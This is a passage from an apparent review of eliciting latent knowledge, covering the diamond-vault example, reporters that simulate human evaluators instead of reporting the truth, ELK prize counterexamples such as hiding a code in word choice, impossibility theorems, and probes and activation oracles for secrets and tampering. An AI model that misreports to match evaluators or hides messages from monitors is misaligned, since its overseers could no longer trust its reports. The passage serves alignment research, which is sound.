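An AUROC of 0.99 is better than nearly all the detectors above achieved on new classes or translated texts. Obvious cases are much easier to detect. If the three ordinary coordinates follow bell curves, a threshold at a Mahalanobis distance of 4.6 gives a false alarm rate of 0.01%, and the slippery road is at a distance of 30. The base rate causes the most trouble when the hazard moves A's state only a little, or when the vectors have so many coordinates that the movement is lost among the others.

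Requiring several alarms in a row helps if false alarms are independent. Three consecutive frames would then all trigger false alarms 0.0125% of the time, and waiting for them takes only a fifth of a second. But a newly resurfaced street could trigger the detector on every frame, so the real improvement is probably much smaller. Strict thresholds also require a lot of data. With n set-aside states, a conformal p-value can't be below 1/(n + 1), so a threshold of 0.01% requires at least 9,999 states, and frames from the same drive count for less than independent ones.

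### Responding to an alarm

The simplest response is to abstain, so B gets no translation and relies on its own sensors. B has to receive an explicit "no translation" signal, because if the software fills the gap with zeros, B receives (0, 0, 0), which means an uneventful road. Abstaining does little harm when B can cope alone, but on ice it leaves B without a warning.

The system can instead pass on the raw observation and let the target agent interpret it. This works well between language models because the second model can read the text. Suppose rereading the history takes 20 times as long as using a translated cache, which is near the low end of what Kvedaras and Rasymas measured, and 5% of queries require it. The average wait then roughly doubles, but it is still a tenth of the wait without any translation. A false alarm therefore adds some delay but does not reduce accuracy.

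Raw observations are less useful between vehicles. B's encoder may not accept data from A's sensors, and sending video takes more bandwidth than sending three numbers. Even if all the data arrives, B has never learned to interpret observations of ice.

B can avoid the need for a translation by acting cautiously, for example by slowing down whenever A's state is far from the anchors, whatever the reason. With one real alarm in 527, this is worthwhile if the harm it prevents is more than 527 times the harm of slowing down once, which is easily true of a crash. But with a false alarm every two seconds, B would drive slowly all the time, and a slow vehicle on a motorway endangers others. A graded response would work better. B could leave a larger gap to the vehicle ahead at a mild alarm, slow down at a stronger one, and stop or call a human operator only at extreme values. Someone also has to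 decide which actions are cautious in each place, since stopping on a level crossing, for example, is dangerous.

The last response is to obtain a new paired observation. This comes too late for the query that caused the alarm but improves the translation of later ones. Gorbett and Jana provide some evidence from language models. They fitted maps on general text and then added a few texts from the classification task. For encyclopedia entries, with Gemini's model as the target and OpenAI's as the source, accuracy rose from 53.5% to 89.3% with 64 added texts and to 94.1% with 128. For news articles, accuracy for the same pair started at 85.9%, and 128 texts added less than three percentage points.

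Collecting new pairs wastes effort when most alarms are false, because 526 of every 527 staged tests would cover a harmless state. The operator can reduce the waste by grouping similar alarms and testing each group once, starting with the groups farthest from the anchors. A new anchor also lowers the alarm score for everything near it. The nearest-anchor check, for example, stops raising alarms around a single icy anchor even if the recording was faulty. The alarm should therefore stay active in that region until B has passed behavioural checks there.

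## When one party is a human who cannot check the answer

When vehicle B gets a bad translation, people can often tell from its driving. A reporter translates an AI system's internal state into answers for a person. If that person has no other way to find out what happened, they can't tell a wrong answer from a right one.

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI safety, made this problem widely known. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train an AI system to report facts it has worked out internally but doesn't reveal in its ordinary output.

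### A diamond and a camera

Their example is a vault that protects a diamond. The AI system that runs it contains a predictor, a network that takes the camera feed and a planned sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. Many plans are too complicated to follow, so people judge each plan by its predicted video, and the system carries out plans whose videos look good to them.

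A plan can produce a good video by replacing the diamond with a fake or tampering with the camera. But to predict what a hacked camera will show, the predictor probably has to infer that someone will hack it. That information should then be somewhere in the predictor's state vector z, and a reporter could use it to answer "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

The predictor is the source agent here, and the person is the target agent. The anchors are situations in which people are sure what happened, each paired with their answer. Christiano and colleagues suggest collecting them while a weak AI runs the vault, since any tampering it attempts will be obvious. They describe two reporters that fit such anchors perfectly:

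- The direct translator converts the predictor's own account of the room into human terms. If the predictor records what is at each point in space, the direct translator looks for the diamond among those points and reports "on the pedestal" or "in the robber's bag".
- The human simulator extracts only the actions and the predicted video from z, then works out what a person who saw them would believe.

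| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator | Can people label it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| diamond in place, camera working | yes | yes | yes |
| robber takes the diamond in full view | no | no | yes |
| robber hangs a crooked photograph in front of the camera | no | no | yes |
| robber feeds the camera a perfect fake | no | yes | no |

Adding more anchors of the same kind can't distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator. A situation z can become an anchor only if people judge it correctly, which means only if the human simulator's answer, H(z), equals the direct translator's, T(z). The two reporters therefore agree on every anchor, however many there are. An operator who lacks anchors from icy conditions can collect some, but nobody can collect anchors for the last row, because a fake that people could recognise would belong in the row above.

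Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse. If people wrongly label one fake as "yes", the human simulator reproduces the mistake and the direct translator doesn't, so training favours the human simulator.

### Getting better labels

An obvious response is to get labels from someone who knows more than the observer. For example, an operator could secretly tamper with the camera and then label the result. Suppose people could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software, and the operator exploits number 9. An observer who checks only for numbers 12, 17 and 90 sees nothing wrong. The operator's label is "no", so a reporter that imitates this observer gets the answer wrong and training penalises it.

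However, a reporter that imitates an observer who checks for all 100 weaknesses would still fit every label. It would fail only when the tampering relied on something no human knows, such as an obscure physical effect in the camera's transistors.

AI assistants could teach people about transistors too, but a reporter could then imitate the better-informed people. Christiano and colleagues argue that teaching may never close the gap between people and the predictor, because training a network could uncover facts with fewer resources than any process that also makes people understand them. The predictor would then always contain some information that people and their assistants, with similar resources, lacked.

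These are worst-case arguments. The researchers reject a method as soon as they can describe one consistent situation in which it fails, however unlikely. In their main test case, the predictor and the human both reason with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of variables linked by probabilities. The researchers accept that real AI systems are messier. Their counterexamples therefore show that a method has no guarantee, but give little information about how often it would fail.

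### Rewarding something besides correct answers

If both reporters fit the anchors, something else in training has to favor the direct translator. In 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for ideas and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* (ELK is short for eliciting latent knowledge) groups most of them by the counterexample that defeats them.

One proposal was to train reporters by rewarding answers that change when the predictor's state changes, even if the video stays the same. If two situations produce identical videos, one with the real diamond and one with a perfect fake, the human simulator has to give the same answer for both, while the direct translator distinguishes them.

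The counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's state, z, as a source of random numbers. Suppose a person who watched the video would put the chance of tampering at 5%. The reporter scrambles the digits of z and answers "tampered" for 5% of the possible results. Its answers vary with the state and look plausible over many cases, but they have nothing to do with whether anyone tampered.

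Some entrants tried to fix this by requiring the answers to help a second AI with a task, such as guessing the predictor's state. A reporter can meet this requirement by hiding a code in its choice of words. If the rules fix the wording, it can hide the code in answers that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. The Alignment Research Center considered this second strategy a substantial extra assumption, and gave prizes to proposals that failed only against it.

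Another idea was to penalise abrupt changes in the answers. Suppose a robber raises a screen in front of the camera, taking one second on the first attempt, half a second on the next, and so on, until the tenth attempt fits between two frames. The room changes very little between the ninth and tenth attempts, so the direct translator gives nearly the same answers, but the human simulator switches from "the diamond is gone" to "the diamond is there".

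This works only if similar situations have similar state vectors. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, inserting "not" barely changes the state but greatly changes the situation it describes. The direct translator would then be the one whose answers change abruptly.

Christiano and colleagues had already considered penalising complexity, because the human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, whereas the direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary. But the dictionary may grow with the predictor, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. Suppose that model takes a million numbers, and the dictionary takes 10,000 for a small predictor and ten million for a large one. The penalty then selects the direct translator for the small predictor and the human simulator for the large one. Tests on today's systems could therefore give false reassurance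 about later ones.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes penalising computing time as more promising, because the direct translator can reuse conclusions the predictor has already reached, while the human simulator has to reason from the video again. The paper does not rule out that a clever choice of training questions could make this advantage large enough for training to favour the direct translator. Christiano put the chance that there is a solution that works even in the worst case at perhaps 50%.

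More recently, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposed using evaluators of different quality and telling a language model during training how good the oversight behind each example was. When the model is used, it is told that the evaluator is ideal, in the hope that it will draw on everything it knows.

The 2022 contest included a similar idea, and the reply to it seems to apply here too. A model can fit such data by learning how labels were produced at each level of quality. None of the labels came from an ideal evaluator, so to predict what one would say, the model has to extrapolate beyond every quality level in the data. It might extrapolate towards the truth, or towards the answers of a slightly more careful human who still misses the tampering.

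### Two impossibility theorems

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned part of this argument into mathematics. They represent the world as a causal influence diagram, a graph that shows which variables affect which, what the agent observes when it answers, and what earns it a reward. The evaluator, which may be a person or some other mechanism, rewards an answer if it matches the evaluator's own best guess. The theorems use these definitions:

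- An answer is honest if it gives the value that the agent considers most probable. A football referee who trusts a reliable linesman can be honest and still be wrong.
- An agent is robustly capable on a set of distributions if it earns the highest possible expected reward on each of them. A distribution is a version of the environment, such as one in which a wind gauge has jammed.
- An evaluation simulator answers with whatever the evaluator would believe. The human simulator is the case where the evaluator is a person.

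Theorem 5.1 states that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest and is the evaluation simulator. A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent observes, the evaluator's most probable answer differs from the answer most likely to be true.

Suppose the agent is 95% sure that the diamond is gone, but evaluators who see this kind of video say "still there" 80% of the time. Answering "gone" earns 0.2 on average and "still there" earns 0.8, so the optimal agent answers "still there". Random slips don't have this effect. If evaluators know the truth but press the wrong button 20% of the time, "gone" earns 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.77 on average, so the optimal agent answers honestly.

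The proof shows that the agent must copy the evaluator where the learnable mistakes occur. If the agent is optimal only on the training distributions, the proof doesn't determine its answers elsewhere. The stricter of the paper's two definitions of robust capability requires the agent to maximise the same reward on every possible distribution, and an agent that does this must copy the evaluator everywhere.

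By Theorem 5.2, training may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent even when the evaluator never makes a mistake on the training distributions. This holds if the evaluator does make a mistake on at least one other distribution and the training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable on the training distributions.

The proof compares two goals, matching the truth and matching the evaluator. The same answers satisfy both goals throughout training, so an agent with either goal is fully capable there. The goals differ on the distribution where the evaluator errs. The strategy may return any capable agent, so it may return the one whose goal is to match the evaluator.

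The proof's conclusion follows almost immediately from the assumption of indifference, which Friedl and colleagues define to mean that, for all the developers know, the training algorithm could return either agent. The theorem is still useful because it shows that a solution needs some reason to expect training to return the honest agent, other than that agent's correct answers in training.

Both theorems rest on further assumptions:

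- The agent's model of the world contains the same variables as the world itself, and the agent isn't mistaken about what it observes.
- The developers and the agent agree on these variables, and every question refers unambiguously to one of them.
- The evaluator reasons from a correct model of the world, although it may not observe everything.
- Theorem 5.1 holds for almost all environments with a single decision and a single reward, provided that the best decision depends on the environment and that the decision affects nothing except the reward. A reporter whose answers determine which plan the vault carries out may violate the last condition.

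Because the variables are shared, the theorems don't address a problem that takes up much of the 2021 report, which is that a predictor might not represent the world in terms of diamonds and rooms at all. This makes the result stronger in one way, since honesty isn't guaranteed even when translation between concepts is trivial. But the theorems don't establish what an honest answer would be if the agent had no counterpart for the concept in the question, as when B has no state that means "ice".

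They also leave open how likely the bad outcome is, since "may produce" covers anything from a one-in-a-million chance to near certainty. Real training methods favour some solutions over others, and nobody knows whether they favour direct translation. The impossibility result covers only strategies that depend on the agent's behaviour, so it doesn't apply to a method that looks inside the model and rejects evaluation simulators. Friedl and colleagues suggest using such methods to provide feedback.

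### Probes for what a model knows

Experimenters study these methods with questions whose answers they know but keep out of the training data. They can then measure whether a reporter generalizes beyond its anchors, but they can't test it on questions whose answers nobody can check.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) uses language models fine-tuned to answer correctly when "Alice" appears in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" does. The researchers trained probes only on Alice's easy questions, then tested them on Bob's hard questions. They scored the probes only on questions where Alice and Bob disagree, so an AUROC of 1 means that the probe matches the truth and 0 means that it matches Bob's wrong answers.

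Training the probes only on easy questions made them slightly worse on hard ones. The best method closed 89% of the gap in AUROC between untruthful and truthful contexts, and still closed 75% on questions harder than those in its training data. This is encouraging, because a probe that had only learned to predict the model's output would have matched Bob's answers. However, a harder question of a familiar type may be much closer to the anchors than a new way to fool a camera is.

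The paper also warns that a probe trained without labels finds a direction in the state space but doesn't establish which end means "true", so someone has to choose the sign afterwards. Earlier work found that some probes with random weights reached a high AUROC through this choice alone.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) is closer to the vault example. Each example in it comes with several measurements of whether some outcome occurred. When all of them are positive, the task is to tell whether the outcome was real or the measurements had been manipulated. The labelled data contain no tampering, and the paper gives two reasons. Labelling a tampered case would require an additional measurement, which might also be tampered with, and it may be too hard to build realistic fakes while keeping track of what really happened.

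The methods do get a large unlabelled set in which some cases involve tampering, so they have state vectors from the missing region but not the answers. On the four text datasets, they beat simple baselines in most cases but fell short of the best possible performance. They also assume that people can tolerate some tampering while the detector learns from it.

### Activation oracles

Unlike a probe, which answers only one question, an activation oracle can take any question about another model's state. *Activation Oracles* describes an oracle trained on about a million examples. These were questions about hidden instructions, yes-or-no classifications, and predictions of the words before or after the ones that produced the activations.

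They tested the oracles on models given extra training to keep a secret. In one test, each of 20 models gave hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading a model's internals. In another, the model followed a coded instruction that it wouldn't reveal, and the figures were 59% for the oracle and 52% for the best earlier method. The oracles had not been trained on activations from models with this kind of extra training, and the secrets weren't in the text the models were reading.

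These results suggest that a reporter can work well beyond its anchors. They also support using varied anchors, since ten of twelve combinations of model and task did best with the full mixture of training data. But 21% is low for a safety check. In one of the three secret-keeping tests, a method that used only the model's text beat the oracle. The best such method started a sentence like "The secret is" and let the model finish it.

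*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) describes a problem called text inversion. An oracle can reconstruct the model's input text from the activations, then answer as any reader of that text would. This is much like the human simulator. Such an oracle is right whenever the text reveals the answer, and fails when the answer depends on information that the model has but the text doesn't show.

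To discourage this, they had another language model split the subject model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the first part's text but plausibly answerable from its activations. Switching to these questions raised the oracle's score on their benchmark, where chance is 0, from 0.244 to 0.310. With all their changes, it reached 0.435. They call the gains in capability marginal and report that the improved oracles still often invent details.

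Their advice on measurement shows that a reporter can also fail because its threshold for answering "Yes" is wrong. On a test for sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear, the original oracle's accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing, but its AUROC was 0.83. It usually answered "No", but tended to give "Yes" a higher score when "Yes" was correct. A person who asked the question would get a useless answer, although the information was there. Moving the threshold would fix this, but choosing a new one requires labelled examples, and there are none for undetectable tampering.

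Bauer and colleagues also reduced false claims by asking each question ten times and keeping the answer only if at least 80% of the replies agreed. In their version of the secret-word test, this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but the oracle then answered only 19.4% of the items. The method works when wrong answers differ from one another, but an oracle that had learned to simulate a human observer could give the same wrong answer all ten times.

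An oracle can also miss a concept that a state represents. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies such blind spots in fine-tuned oracles, and separates what a state represents from what the oracle can put into words. The predictor may have represented tampering even if the oracle reports no sign of it.

### Whether a narrow dataset can be enough

Christiano and colleagues use "ontology identification" to mean finding out how a predictor's concepts correspond to human ones. Researchers disagree about whether anyone could automate this using only a narrow set of easy cases.

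One argument against it starts by supposing that such a method exists and comes with two guarantees. Its reporter never answers "yes, the diamond is safe" when the diamond isn't safe, and it answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set. The method could then extend its own training data:

1. Fit a reporter on the easy cases.
2. Add the new cases that it accepts to the easy set. The first guarantee means that their labels are correct.
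3. Fit another reporter on the larger set, with a new predictor if necessary, and repeat.

If this can always continue, it stops only when no cases are left. A small dataset about ordinary diamonds would then settle even very strange cases, where the right answer can depend on what people care about. A perfect mirror image of a diamond is as good as the original, while a perfect mirror image of a dog would look healthy but starve, because its molecules would have the wrong handedness to digest any food on Earth. A system could not learn this difference from easy questions about diamonds and dogs. Supporters of the argument conclude that no method can have both guarantees, though they admit they have no formal proof.

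Critics point out that the set can grow forever without reaching a new kind of tampering. For example, each reporter might accept videos one frame longer than the last one did, which would satisfy both guarantees every time.

Others reply that strange cases don't matter, because the reporter could answer "unclear" for a mirror-image dog and the system could choose plans whose results are plainly good. Christiano and colleagues likewise restrict their problem to questions with unambiguous answers. The counterargument is that a system has to know what people value to recognise which cases are unclear, since mirroring is harmless for one object and fatal for another. That seems right for mirror images, but in many cases of camera tampering the diamond is plainly gone, and people just can't see that it is.

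A more basic objection is that the first guarantee is too strong even without repetition. If two possible worlds agree on every easy case but disagree about one hard case, a reporter that must never wrongly answer "yes" has to answer "no" to the hard case in both worlds, unless a further assumption rules one of them out. Defenders respond that the same reasoning would imply that computers can't learn to tell cats from dogs, which they do very well. But image classifiers aren't guaranteed to be right in every case, and they do make mistakes.

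If we weaken the guarantee, the paradox mostly disappears. Suppose each round has an independent 99% chance of adding no false label. After 100 rounds, the chance that all the labels are correct is about 37%, so the process no longer yields a trustworthy answer to every question. Accepting only cases where several reporters agree would slow the decline only to the extent that the reporters make different mistakes. A reporter fitted on easy cases could still be right about most hard ones, but we can't estimate from this argument how often that would happen.
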